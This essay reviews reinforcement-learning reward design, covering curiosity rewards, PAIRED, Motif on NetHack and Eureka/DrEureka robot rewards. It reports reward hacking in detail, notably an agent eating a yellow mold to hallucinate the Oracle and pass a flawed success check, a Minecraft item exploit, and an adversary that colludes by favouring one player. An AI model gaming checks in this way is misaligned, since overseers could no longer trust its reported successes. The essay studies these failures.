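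Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. In the lamp example, the room's error drops from 64 to 16 and then to 4, which gives rewards of 48 and 12. The lamp's error stays at 4, so the lamp gives no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to this idea with Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the model. *How to Stay Curious* keeps prediction error as the reward but discounts the part it estimates to come from randomness that training can't remove.

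Other methods change how observations are encoded. One trains the encoding φ to predict, from two successive observations, which action the agent took. The encoding then tends to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest, so it leaves out a television playing in the corner unless the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. The maze experiment, where the agent had such a control, used this as one of its two encodings. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of encoding with a nearest-neighbour memory. That combination should have suited the Pokémon town, where the agent's button presses don't move the flowers.

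Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the output of another, which has fixed random weights. Both networks receive the current observation, and neither predicts future ones. The fixed network's output for a given picture never changes, so a picture that comes back often enough stops earning reward, whatever order the pictures come in. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) keeps a memory but measures distance by the number of steps the agent would need to get from a stored observation to the new one. An agent on a sofa in front of a television is then close to everything it has just seen, even if no two pictures look alike.

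These remedies work only against particular kinds of television. *BAMDP Shaping* notes that an agent using one method would ignore a television that switches between a few preset images, but could stay forever in front of one that keeps showing new images. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), a simulation study, presents a curiosity reward based on the agent's internal model of hidden states as more resilient to noise than one based on prediction error, though this does not necessarily make it immune.

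### The humanoid that did not use its feet

The memory formula can also compare whole ways of behaving. In a method called novelty search, a program describes each behaviour by a few measurements and favours behaviours far from earlier ones. Batra and colleagues built on this idea to find as many ways of walking as possible for a simulated humanoid, including ones that scored poorly at first, because a poor gait can lead to a good one. They measured the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground, from 0 for a foot that never touches it to 1 for a foot that never leaves it.

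Walking benchmarks normally end a run when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and helps the agent learn. Otherwise, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor for the rest of the run, the penalties for thrashing count against the earlier good steps. Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what their method would find without it. They had assumed that foot-contact values near 0 were out of reach, since a robot cannot walk without touching the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with contact values near 0 for both feet.

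Dharna and colleagues, who published Batra's account, class this as an exploit of a weakness in the environment. They compare it with an earlier six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without putting its feet down. Comparing it with the flower-watcher makes their classification less convincing. Whidden wanted an agent that travelled, but it stayed at home by the flowers. Batra and colleagues wanted to know which combinations of foot contact were possible, and the humanoid produced one that they had ruled out, so for their purpose the behaviour was a discovery, though an unintended one.

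The same gait would be a defect to someone who wanted a robot that walks. A reward for forward movement does not require the robot to stay upright. The rule about torso height had required it, although its official purpose was to make training more stable and use less compute. Anyone who removes such a rule for technical reasons may also remove a requirement that the designer intended.

### Paying a level designer by the gap between two players

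Novelty formulas use only an agent's own experience. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which computes a reward from the scores of other agents. It is meant to generate training environments automatically, so that an agent learns to cope with places it has never seen. Random environments rarely contain anything as structured as a maze, while a program that earns reward whenever the agent fails can make the task impossible by walling off the goal.

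PAIRED trains three agents together. The adversary designs environments, the protagonist is the agent that people want to train, and the antagonist is a second player for comparison. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible score in that environment. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the antagonist's score takes its place:

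REGRET(θ) = U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)

Here θ is the environment the adversary designed, π_A and π_P are the policies of the antagonist and the protagonist, and U_θ is the return a policy earns in θ. In practice each player makes several attempts, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. A larger gap benefits the adversary and the antagonist and hurts the protagonist.

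The adversary earns nothing when both players score the same, as in an impossible maze, where both score 0. It has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, and it earns the most from the easiest of these. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, a player that reached the goal received 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that needs 50 steps scores 0.82, and one that needs 200 scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the adversary earns almost three times as much from the shorter one. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to make the mazes harder.

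Protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials on a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail reached it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never reached it.

Dharna and colleagues recount an attempt to use PAIRED in robotics in which training failed. The adversary applied forces while the robot was moving, by changing the resistance of a joint, instead of building an environment in advance. It appeared to be telling the two players apart. It used noticeably stronger forces on the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores. The adversary's reward measured only that gap.

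The regret estimate assumes that both players face the same θ. Once the adversary can treat them differently, it earns

U_θ₁(π_A) − U_θ₂(π_P)

where θ₁ is the gentle treatment and θ₂ the harsh one. This number can be large even if the two policies are identical, so it no longer shows whether the protagonist has anything left to learn. A maze gives the adversary no such opening, because it finishes the maze before either player enters.

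The researchers did not fully establish how the adversary recognised the players. The two policies may have diverged during training until each had its own typical postures and movements. The adversary could then have used stronger forces in the states where the protagonist tended to be, without any other sign of who was playing. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that identified it. Dharna and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. They call the behaviour collusion, though two agents that each learn to increase the same number could arrive at it without any agreement.

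PAIRED depends on the partnership between the adversary and the antagonist, so breaking it up is not an obvious remedy. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do their best against it. In versions they tried where the antagonist's role passed between agents, so that no lasting partnership could form, the protagonists learned to solve less complex mazes.

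The robot experiment in their published paper restricts the adversary's information instead. The robot is a simulated one-legged hopper, and the adversary adds a twisting force at each joint. The adversary's only input is the number of the current time step, and it applies the same forces to both players, so it cannot identify a player or favour one. With this setup, the task stayed solvable, and the trained hoppers coped better with changes in mass and friction than hoppers trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail.

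## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

Novelty formulas reward useless new sights as much as useful ones. A language model can often tell them apart, because its training text covers doors, keys and monsters. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used a language model to generate a reward for NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. The dungeon is different in every game, and a player who dies has to start again with a new character.

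### From preferences to a reward

NetHack displays a line of text on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers' method, Motif, treats these messages as descriptions of what has just happened. To collect them, the researchers trained agents to maximise the game's score and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, to cover both poor and better play. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens from these games and gave the messages in each pair to the largest version of Meta's language model Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters.

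The prompt for Llama 2 contained instructions to write down its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose the first, the second or neither. It also included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. In one example, Llama 2 compared a message about a staircase and a helmet with a message about solid stone. It chose the staircase message because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the message described a staircase going up.

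A reward model then learned to reproduce these choices. It used the Bradley–Terry rule, with single messages in place of video clips, and training minimised the loss

L = −E[ [y = 1] log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + [y = 2] log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + [y = neither] log √( P(o₁ ≻ o₂) · P(o₂ ≻ o₁) ) ]

where o₁ and o₂ are the two messages, y is Llama 2's answer, and P(o₁ ≻ o₂) is the probability that the reward model assigns to a preference for o₁. Each bracket such as [y = 1] equals 1 if Llama 2 gave that answer and 0 if it did not. The last term deals with pairs for which Llama 2 had no preference. If the reward model assigns such a pair a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 1.20, so training pulls the rewards of the two messages together.

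The researchers did not give the agent this number directly. They rescaled it and computed

r_int(m) = r_φ(m) / N(m)^β if r_φ(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where r_φ(m) is the reward model's number for message m and N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. They set the threshold ε at the median, to remove noise from Llama 2's less reliable judgements. The threshold also removed the reward model's dislikes. Messages about kicking the player's kitten ranked near the bottom, but the agent received 0 for them, as it did for any dull message.

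The researchers set β to 3, so a message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. An agent that triggered the same message forever would collect only about 1.2 in total. When they removed the division, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about handling armour and weapons, which makes sense for a NetHack player, but the agent's set of actions didn't let it use them. It kept trying anyway, much as the *Pokémon* agent stayed by the flowers.

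Finally, the researchers added the generated reward to the reward that came with the task:

r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_task

Klissarov and colleagues call r_int an intrinsic reward, though only the count depends on the agent's own experience. The preferences come from Llama 2, which had no further role after comparing the pairs and received no data from the new agent's play.

### Outscoring agents trained on the score

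Agents trained only on the generated reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this was the first time an agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had beaten one trained on the environment's reward in a complex game where that reward is fairly frequent.

Agents trained on the score hurried down the stairs, because each new level brought points and more gold, and they met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the generated reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards together gave up some of that lifespan to go deeper, but they fought better when they got there.

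The agents differed most clearly in how they treated the pet that accompanies the player from the start. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet can cost the agent points by killing monsters before the agent does. Agents trained on the generated reward killed the pet in 33.4% of games, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

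The prompt explains part of the gain, since it included the score and three ways to raise it. But the generated reward also worked well when the researchers removed those hints and Llama 2 had to rely on what it had learned about the game in training. They attribute much of the improvement to rewards that come early. Opening a door earns no points but often leads to something that does, and the generated reward credits the agent as soon as it opens the door. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' gridworld helped in the same way.

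The agents could have scored higher without getting closer to winning. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a critique of the software in which researchers train these agents, points out that monsters appear endlessly on every level, so an agent that survives on the easy levels can keep scoring by killing them without making progress. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition did this.

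Changing the prompt changed the agents' behaviour in mostly predictable ways. Agents trained with a prompt that favoured gold collected 106% more of it than agents trained with the hint-free prompt, and those trained with a prompt that favoured combat made 150% more kills. The combat prompt did not exclude the agent's pet, and it also moved the message "Really attack the little dog?" up the ranking.

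### The yellow mold

The Oracle is a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. In the oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for getting next to the Oracle and nothing for progress along the way. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. For this task, Klissarov and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 10, so a message worth 1 added 0.1 to the agent's reward, while completing the task added 500.

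Pierluca D'Oro, one of the two lead researchers, summarised the results in the post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle and learned nothing. Agents trained on the generated reward alone played well but never found it either. Agents trained on the sum of the two completed the task about 30% of the time.

The researchers then watched the successful games and saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It wandered for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a random, constantly changing creature. The agent found a monster, stood beside it without attacking, and waited until the game displayed it as the Oracle, which the environment recorded as a success.

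The environment declared the task complete if the Oracle's symbol appeared in a cell next to the agent's. This check failed because it used the displayed map, and hallucination changes how a monster is displayed without changing which monster is there. The real Oracle was still several levels below. The abbreviation "Hallu" appeared at the bottom of the screen throughout, but the check didn't use it.

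A NetHack player who commented on D'Oro's post doubted that this could work so often. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so an agent would have to spend around 137 turns beside one to have a 30% chance of seeing it as the Oracle, and a beginner's character would probably die first. The commenter wondered whether the check accepted any creature shown as @, the symbol for the Oracle and some 80 others. If so, the agent could have passed the check more easily by standing next to a shopkeeper.

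One of the lead researchers looked into it and replied that the check did require the Oracle's own symbol. The agent had avoided the danger by pressing Enter, which changed the monster's appearance without using any game time, so the monster could not attack between changes. The agent could stand still and press Enter until the monster looked like the Oracle. The paper makes the trick sound riskier than it was, because it says the agent has to avoid fighting and hope to survive the encounter.

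If every monster is equally likely to appear, about 890 presses give the agent a 90% chance of seeing the Oracle at least once. The environment deducts 0.001 for each action that uses no game time, to discourage wasted moves, so 890 presses incur a penalty of 0.89, compared with the 50 that the agent receives for success.

D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading because the agent interferes with the sensor on which its reward depends. The simulated hand that moved between the camera and the object did something similar, though it misled people rather than a program. Neither agent needed access to the reward's code, because each could earn reward by changing what the judge observed.

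Published accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on how often the trick worked. The 2023 version of the paper and D'Oro's post both report a success rate of about 30%. Dharna and colleagues (2026) give 40%, citing the 2024 conference version. If nobody had watched the games, either rate would have looked like a breakthrough on a task that earlier methods had failed to solve.

### A reworded prompt and a sober Oracle

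Klissarov and colleagues also tested a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. They called the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. They kept the instruction about maximising the score. They then had Llama 2 compare the same pairs again and trained a new reward model and new agents.

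These agents went down through the dungeon and found the real Oracle, even though the unchanged check would still have accepted a hallucination. On the score task, however, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts.

The rewording changed some of Llama 2's choices, which changed the generated reward and so what the agents practised early in training. The oracle task gives no partial credit, so the task reward strengthens whichever route an agent happens to complete first. A slight shift in the generated reward could therefore determine which of two very different strategies an agent learns. This would also explain why the score task was less sensitive to the wording, since many styles of play earn points there. The experiment compared only two prompts, so it does not show which changes in wording mattered. D'Oro concludes that engineers may find it hard to predict whether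 a system of this kind will behave as intended.

The researchers also corrected the task with a version called oracle-sober, in which the agent succeeds only if it is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. They changed only this condition for success and did not change the generated reward. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than before, so they could learn the intended route and had used the other one because it was available and easier.

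*MaestroMotif* (2024), later work by the same group, asks agents to reach the Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, instead of the Oracle. The stated reason is that players must pass through the Delphi to win but don't have to meet the Oracle. The change also helps prevent the exploit, because hallucinating alters how monsters look but does not move the agent to another level.

The episode also weakens the common assumption that a reward given only at the end of a task accurately reflects the goal. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), another paper on generating rewards with language models, describes a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise as easy to define and accurate, but hard to learn from. The oracle reward was of this kind, but it proved inaccurate once an agent became good enough to earn it.

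### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour when used alone can lead to unacceptable behaviour when an agent trains on their sum. The experiments on the oracle task compare as follows.

| Rewards | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Oracle's symbol next to the agent | No success, nothing learned |
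| Generated reward only | Oracle's symbol next to the agent | No success, but cautious and competent play |
| Both, original prompt | Oracle's symbol next to the agent | About 30% success, by hallucinating |
| Both, reworded prompt | Oracle's symbol next to the agent | Success by going down to the Oracle |
| Both, original prompt | The same, and no hallucination | Success by going down to the Oracle, but less often |

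The first three results fit the description, but they do not show that the task reward alone was sound. Agents trained on it did no harm because they never learned to do anything. D'Oro acknowledges this by calling one behaviour incompetent and the other competent, while counting both as aligned. A hallucinated Oracle earns the same 50 as the real one, so an agent able to learn from the task reward alone would also have an incentive to use the shortcut. The flaw was in the environment before anyone added a generated reward, and correcting the check removed it.

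Llama 2 did not suggest the trick, since it had only compared pairs of messages from other agents' games, under a prompt that did not mention the Oracle. A commenter who had discussed the work with one of the researchers also said that reinforcement learning found the trick, and that the generated reward helped by making the agent more capable in general.

Other ways of encouraging exploration did not lead to the exploit. The researchers tried several novelty rewards, including random network distillation, and a version of Motif that gave every message the same reward without using Llama 2. None made meaningful progress on the oracle task. An agent has to live for thousands of steps and kill a particular monster before it can start hallucinating, and the agent trained on Llama 2's preferences learned to survive and fight.

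Agents also completed the oracle task much more consistently when their rewards came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than when they came from the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. The researchers present this as better performance. But these agents used the original prompt, with which success meant hallucinating, so the larger model probably produced more reward hacking.

The generated reward may also have helped by leading the agent to prompts about eating corpses. Its highest-ranked messages included several about killing monsters and two of these prompts, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent trained on it would often kill a monster, stand over the corpse and get the prompt, and would then need only one key press to eat a yellow mold. The last part of the trick, standing next to a monster without attacking it, went against the generated reward, which favoured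 messages about hitting monsters, so the agent could only have learned it from the task reward.

The generated reward made the agent capable enough to reach a flaw that already existed, and it influenced which of the two routes to success the agent found, as the reworded prompt showed. One could test whether combining the two rewards matters by training an agent on the generated reward, then removing it and continuing with the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate the Oracle, its skills would be enough to explain the exploit, without the combination of rewards.

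Composition is still a reason to test rewards together as well as separately, because an engineer who trained one agent on each reward and inspected both agents would have seen nothing wrong. D'Oro suspects that similar problems could appear in chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once. The NetHack experiments offer no direct evidence about chatbots.

Dharna and colleagues favour the explanation based on ability. They conclude that people should not assume an environment is free of exploits just because earlier methods found none. They also describe a similar case in Minecraft, where OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent could click on a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment to make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent still received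 a reward for it. A person had written this reward function, and the agent's ability came from the videos.

The Minecraft researchers saw no such behaviour in an agent trained further on the first few minutes of human games, where players craft basic tools properly. They suggest this agent was better at the real task from the start. A false crafting table cannot produce a pickaxe, so an agent that has learned to earn the later rewards loses them by using the trick. In NetHack, the game ended as soon as the environment accepted the false Oracle, so the agent lost nothing by skipping the journey.

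## Robot rewards written as code by a language model

In the NetHack experiments, a neural network encoded Llama 2's preferences, so nobody could read them as rules. A language model can also write the reward function as a program. This approach suits robotics because a simulator already stores the quantities such a program needs, including joint angles, speeds and object positions. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) searches for a reward function among candidates written by a language model.

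### How Eureka searches

Eureka gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, along with part of the simulator's source code. A script had removed everything except the code that computes the agent's observations, so GPT-4 could see which variables existed but not any reward that a person had already written. The prompt also included general advice, such as to return each component of the reward separately as well as the total, but no example rewards for the task.

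1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each working candidate.
3. The fitness measure F scores every policy, and the candidate with the highest score wins the round.
4. A script summarises the winner's training, listing the value of F and of each reward component at regular intervals.
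5. GPT-4 receives the winning code and this summary, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times for each task, training up to 400 policies per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The summary in step 4 helps GPT-4 work out what to change, and earlier reward searches had nothing like it. In one reward search for a running humanoid, the component for upright posture stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 throughout training, while the component for speed rose from about 1 to more than 200. The prompt advised that training cannot optimise a component that barely changes, and that such a component should be rescaled, rewritten or removed. GPT-4 rescaled both components and added a penalty for energy use, and the best value of F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and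 colleagues gave GPT-4 only the values of F, the average score on one of their two sets of tasks fell by 28.6%.

### A penalty that works backwards

Ma and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can read and edit Eureka's rewards. One of their examples shows why someone should. A simulated hand with five fingers has to turn an object to a target orientation. With shorter names, the reward that GPT-4 wrote in the second round is:

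```
difference = abs(dot(object, target) - 1) / 2
match      = exp(-20 * difference)
spin       = length(angular_velocity)
penalty    = exp(-10 * (spin - 5)) if spin > 5, else 0
reward     = match - penalty
```

The simulator represents each orientation with four numbers. The function `dot` multiplies the object's numbers by the target's, pair by pair, and adds up the results. The sum is 1 when the two sets are the same, which makes the difference 0 and the match 1. At a difference of 0.1 the match drops to 0.14, so the agent gets little reward until the object is close to its target orientation.

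GPT-4 added the penalty to discourage fast spinning, according to the explanation it wrote with the code. But above the threshold of 5, the penalty shrinks as the spin gets faster. It is almost 1 just above 5, about 0.007 at 5.5 and practically zero at 6, so an agent that is losing reward at the threshold can recover it by spinning the object faster.

F still rose, from 9.29 successful turns in a row to 10.43. This might have been luck, because Eureka trained only one policy on each candidate at this stage. Or penalising a narrow band of speeds may have helped the agent learn. Either way, the search would not have rejected the line, because it compared candidates only by F. The example reward in the main part of the paper contains a penalty of the same form.

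### The results of 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that on 83% of the tasks, its rewards did better than those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, with a mean gain of 52%.

The 83% corresponds to 24 tasks, including tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward. Ma and colleagues calculated the mean gain on a scale where an agent trained directly on F scores 0 and an agent trained on the human reward scores 1. They capped Eureka's score at 3 on each task before averaging so that a few very high scores would not dominate the mean. On one task, opening a cabinet, a reward from Eureka scored almost 12.

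The benchmark's designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards using the same learning algorithm and the same F later used to evaluate them. Booth and colleagues had shown that rewards chosen this way can fail with a different learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka in a second simulator, where it again beat the human reward, but they ran a new search there instead of reusing a reward from the first.

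Eureka's most striking result was pen spinning. The researchers first used Eureka to find a reward for turning a pen to random orientations in a simulated hand, and trained a policy on it. They then continued training the policy with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many consecutive cycles, which no simulated hand of this kind had done before. Policies trained only on the random orientations, or on the spin from scratch, could not complete a single cycle.

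### Rewards unlike the ones people write

Two reward programs can look different and still compute much the same thing. To test whether Eureka's rewards were new, Ma and colleagues computed what the human reward would have given at every step of a training run on a Eureka reward, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means the rewards rise and fall together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to rise when the other falls.

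Most of the correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward did much better on F. Ma and colleagues suggest that human-written rewards are further from the best reward on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different one. They also suggest that Eureka can find principles of reward design that go against human intuition.

The code of their two negative examples supports a less flattering reading. One is another reward for the hand that turns an object, with a correlation of −0.26. It uses the same sum of products, which I will call d here only as a label: d = 1 when the orientations match and d = 0 when they are half a turn apart. But d = −1 is also a match, because four numbers and their negatives describe the same orientation. The reward for orientation is

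exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d))

which gives 1 for a match at d = 1, 1 for an object half a turn away, and 1.65 for a match at d = −1. A comment beside the formula states that the quantity in the exponent stays between 0 and 1, which is wrong whenever d is negative. The agent can still learn the task, since the highest reward is for one form of the correct orientation. But between d = 0 and d = 0.5 the reward falls as the object gets closer to the target, and this may account for some of the negative correlation. It looks more like a slip that training could tolerate than like a new principle.

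The other example is the cabinet, with a correlation of −0.30. Its reward adds terms for a hand near the handle, fingers on the handle, and how far the drawer has opened. The first two can give at most 1 each. The third is exp(20 × opening), which reaches about 55 at an opening of 0.2 and about 2,440 at 0.39, where F records a success. Once the drawer is moving, the agent therefore gains very little reward from how it holds the handle. This design is sensible if the goal is a high F. Like the helpful rewards in Singh and colleagues' gridworld, it leads the agent towards success before F records any.

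A weak correlation is good evidence that GPT-4 was not repeating a human reward it had seen in training. It is weaker evidence that the two rewards would lead to different behaviour. The calculation covers only the situations that one agent encountered, and two rewards can disagree about many of those situations while favouring the same final policy.

A higher F also cannot show that the agent did what people wanted. In one of the 29 tasks, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. F records a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Hands trained with the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. Starting from that reward, Eureka found one that raised the rate to 91%. The hands got much better at bringing the spout to the bucket, but one would have to watch them to know whether they also poured.

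### Teaching a humanoid to run with written comments

Ma and colleagues recognised that the fitness function F may not match what people want, and tried replacing it with a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time, and the person watched the trained humanoid and described in everyday language what was wrong with how it moved.

The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised energy use, extreme joint positions and falling. The humanoid learned to move forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs, staying upright and keeping a foot on the ground. The humanoid's legs now alternated, but its torso was so low that the person compared it to a duck. GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso, and the humanoid then hopped on one foot. The next version was meant to stop the hopping but left out the torso penalty. The person noticed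 and asked GPT-4 to restore it.

Each gait earned reward for speed in a way the person had not thought to exclude. Each comment addressed one such behaviour, and the person could write it only after seeing that behaviour.

GPT-4's code also contained a fault that no one could see by watching the robot. The penalty for having both feet off the ground checks whether two numbers in the list of observations are zero, but in the simulator's code those positions hold the forces at two joints. The foot sensor readings come later in the list, so the penalty could not detect a jump. The squat jumps stopped anyway, presumably because of the other changes or because a new training run happened to find a different gait.

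To judge the result, Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the project. One showed the humanoid trained with the written comments, and the other showed the fastest humanoid that Eureka had produced using F. The humanoid trained with the comments was about a quarter slower, with a speed of 5.58 against 7.53, but 15 of the 20 students preferred it. If the students had chosen at random, 15 or more would have preferred it about 2% of the time.

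The study compared only one policy of each kind, so it does not show how often written comments lead to a better gait. It does show that most viewers can prefer the policy that scores lower on F. The task description asked for the highest possible speed, so the faster humanoid followed its instructions, and a search using F would have discarded the one viewers preferred.

### Why the simulator favours unsafe rewards

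*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to real robots, where, unlike in a simulator, a bad gait can do damage by overloading a motor. In the main test, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second using policies trained entirely in simulation.

Eureka selects rewards by F in the simulator, but the person wants a high F in the real world, and some behaviours that raise F in simulation lower it in reality. A policy can gain speed in simulation by driving the motors too hard or by moving in a way that depends on the simulator's simplified physics. A reward with a penalty for high motor force discourages this, so its policy is usually a little slower and Eureka doesn't select it. GPT-4 then writes the next 16 candidates as variations on a winning reward that lacks the penalty. The search removes safety terms if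 they reduce speed and F does not measure what they protect.

The appendix to DrEureka gives figures for this effect. Ma and colleagues ran the search with two prompts. One asked only for a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. The other also asked for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, an upright orientation, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. In simulation, the policy from the short prompt reached 1.83 metres per second and the policy from the longer one reached 1.70. The fitness measure for each step was exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the speed. Held steadily, these speeds would score 0.89 and 0.70, so the search would rank the first policy clearly higher.

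The first policy moved in simulation with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground, but on the real track the robot fell on its face at the starting line. The second policy walked at 1.21 metres per second there.

The two rewards also differ in structure. The one from the short prompt is a sum:

R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 |a − a′| − 0.25 ‖ω‖

where a and a′ are the current and previous actions and ω is the speed at which the body rotates. It does discourage jerky movement and tumbling, but the height of the torso does not appear in it, so a robot loses nothing by dragging its hip. The reward from the longer prompt is a product of five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, none of which can exceed 1. The factor for height is exp(−5 |h − 0.34|), where h is the height of the torso. If the torso is 0.2 metres too low, the robot keeps only 37% of its reward,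 however well it does otherwise. If any joint passes its limit, the reward for that step is zero. In a sum, enough speed can make up for a bad posture. In this product it cannot.

Adding safety terms by hand after the search is another option, but Ma and colleagues point out that someone then has to define them and choose their size. If the terms are too large, the robot may hardly move. Ma and colleagues preferred to let GPT-4 balance all the terms together.

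The longer prompt changes what GPT-4 proposes but not how the search selects. Among candidates that all contain safety terms, F still gives higher scores to those whose terms slow the robot least. People also have to name the right dangers in the prompt. For a later task, the researchers told GPT-4 roughly how small to make the weight on motor force. They describe DrEureka as working without human supervision, which is true of the search, but the instructions contain a good deal of human knowledge about robots.

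### Separating the reward from the physics

In addition to a safer reward, DrEureka used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. DrEureka tested the policy trained on the new reward while changing one physical property at a time, such as friction, added weight or motor strength. The values at which the policy still worked set the limits for that property. GPT-4 then generated narrower ranges within these limits, along with explanations. For example, it kept the bounciness of surfaces in the lower half of the allowed range because the task did not involve bouncing. Ma and colleagues trained policies on 16 such sets of ranges and tested all of them on the real robot.

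| Reward | Physics in training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance on the 5 m track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without safety instructions | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

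The best real speed happens to equal the simulated speed of the policy that fell over.

The rows with fixed physics differ only in the reward, so the reward alone accounts for the rise in speed from 0 to 1.21. GPT-4's physics ranges then raised the average speed to 1.66. This average is a fairer summary than the best set's 1.83, because the researchers found that set only by testing all 16 on the robot. With human-chosen ranges, the two rewards gave almost the same speed, 1.32 for the human reward and 1.35 for DrEureka's. So DrEureka's lead over the human design seems to come mostly from its physics ranges and very little from its reward.

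The table has no result for training on varied physics with the reward that lacked safety instructions. Varied physics might have made the dragging gait fail in simulation too, and it would then have scored worse on F. So the experiment shows that the safety instructions were enough to get the robot walking, but not that they were necessary.

It also shows that a cautious reward does not guarantee cautious behaviour. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits from the earlier tests, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Their average speed was 0.09 metres per second. They had all trained on the same reward as the policies that walked well.

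Ma and colleagues also had the robot balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-written reward existed. The robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a person held it on a leash to keep it from falling, and for more than four minutes outdoors. In a third task, a robot hand turned a cube. In 20 seconds, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube almost three times as far as the human design. However, the average DrEureka policy dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human design never dropped it.

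### People as the fitness measure

Like the Gran Turismo team, *REvolve* criticises Eureka's need for a fitness function F, arguing that a good F can be as hard to write as a good reward. The objection is strong for driving, because driving well involves more than going fast and avoiding collisions. It is weaker for pen spinning, where counting the spins is much easier than writing a reward that produces them.

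In REvolve's search, people compare pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long. REvolve converts their choices into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, and uses these in place of F. People also tick boxes to mark what they liked and what needs improvement, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a reward. In each of seven rounds, ten people each compared 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons per task.

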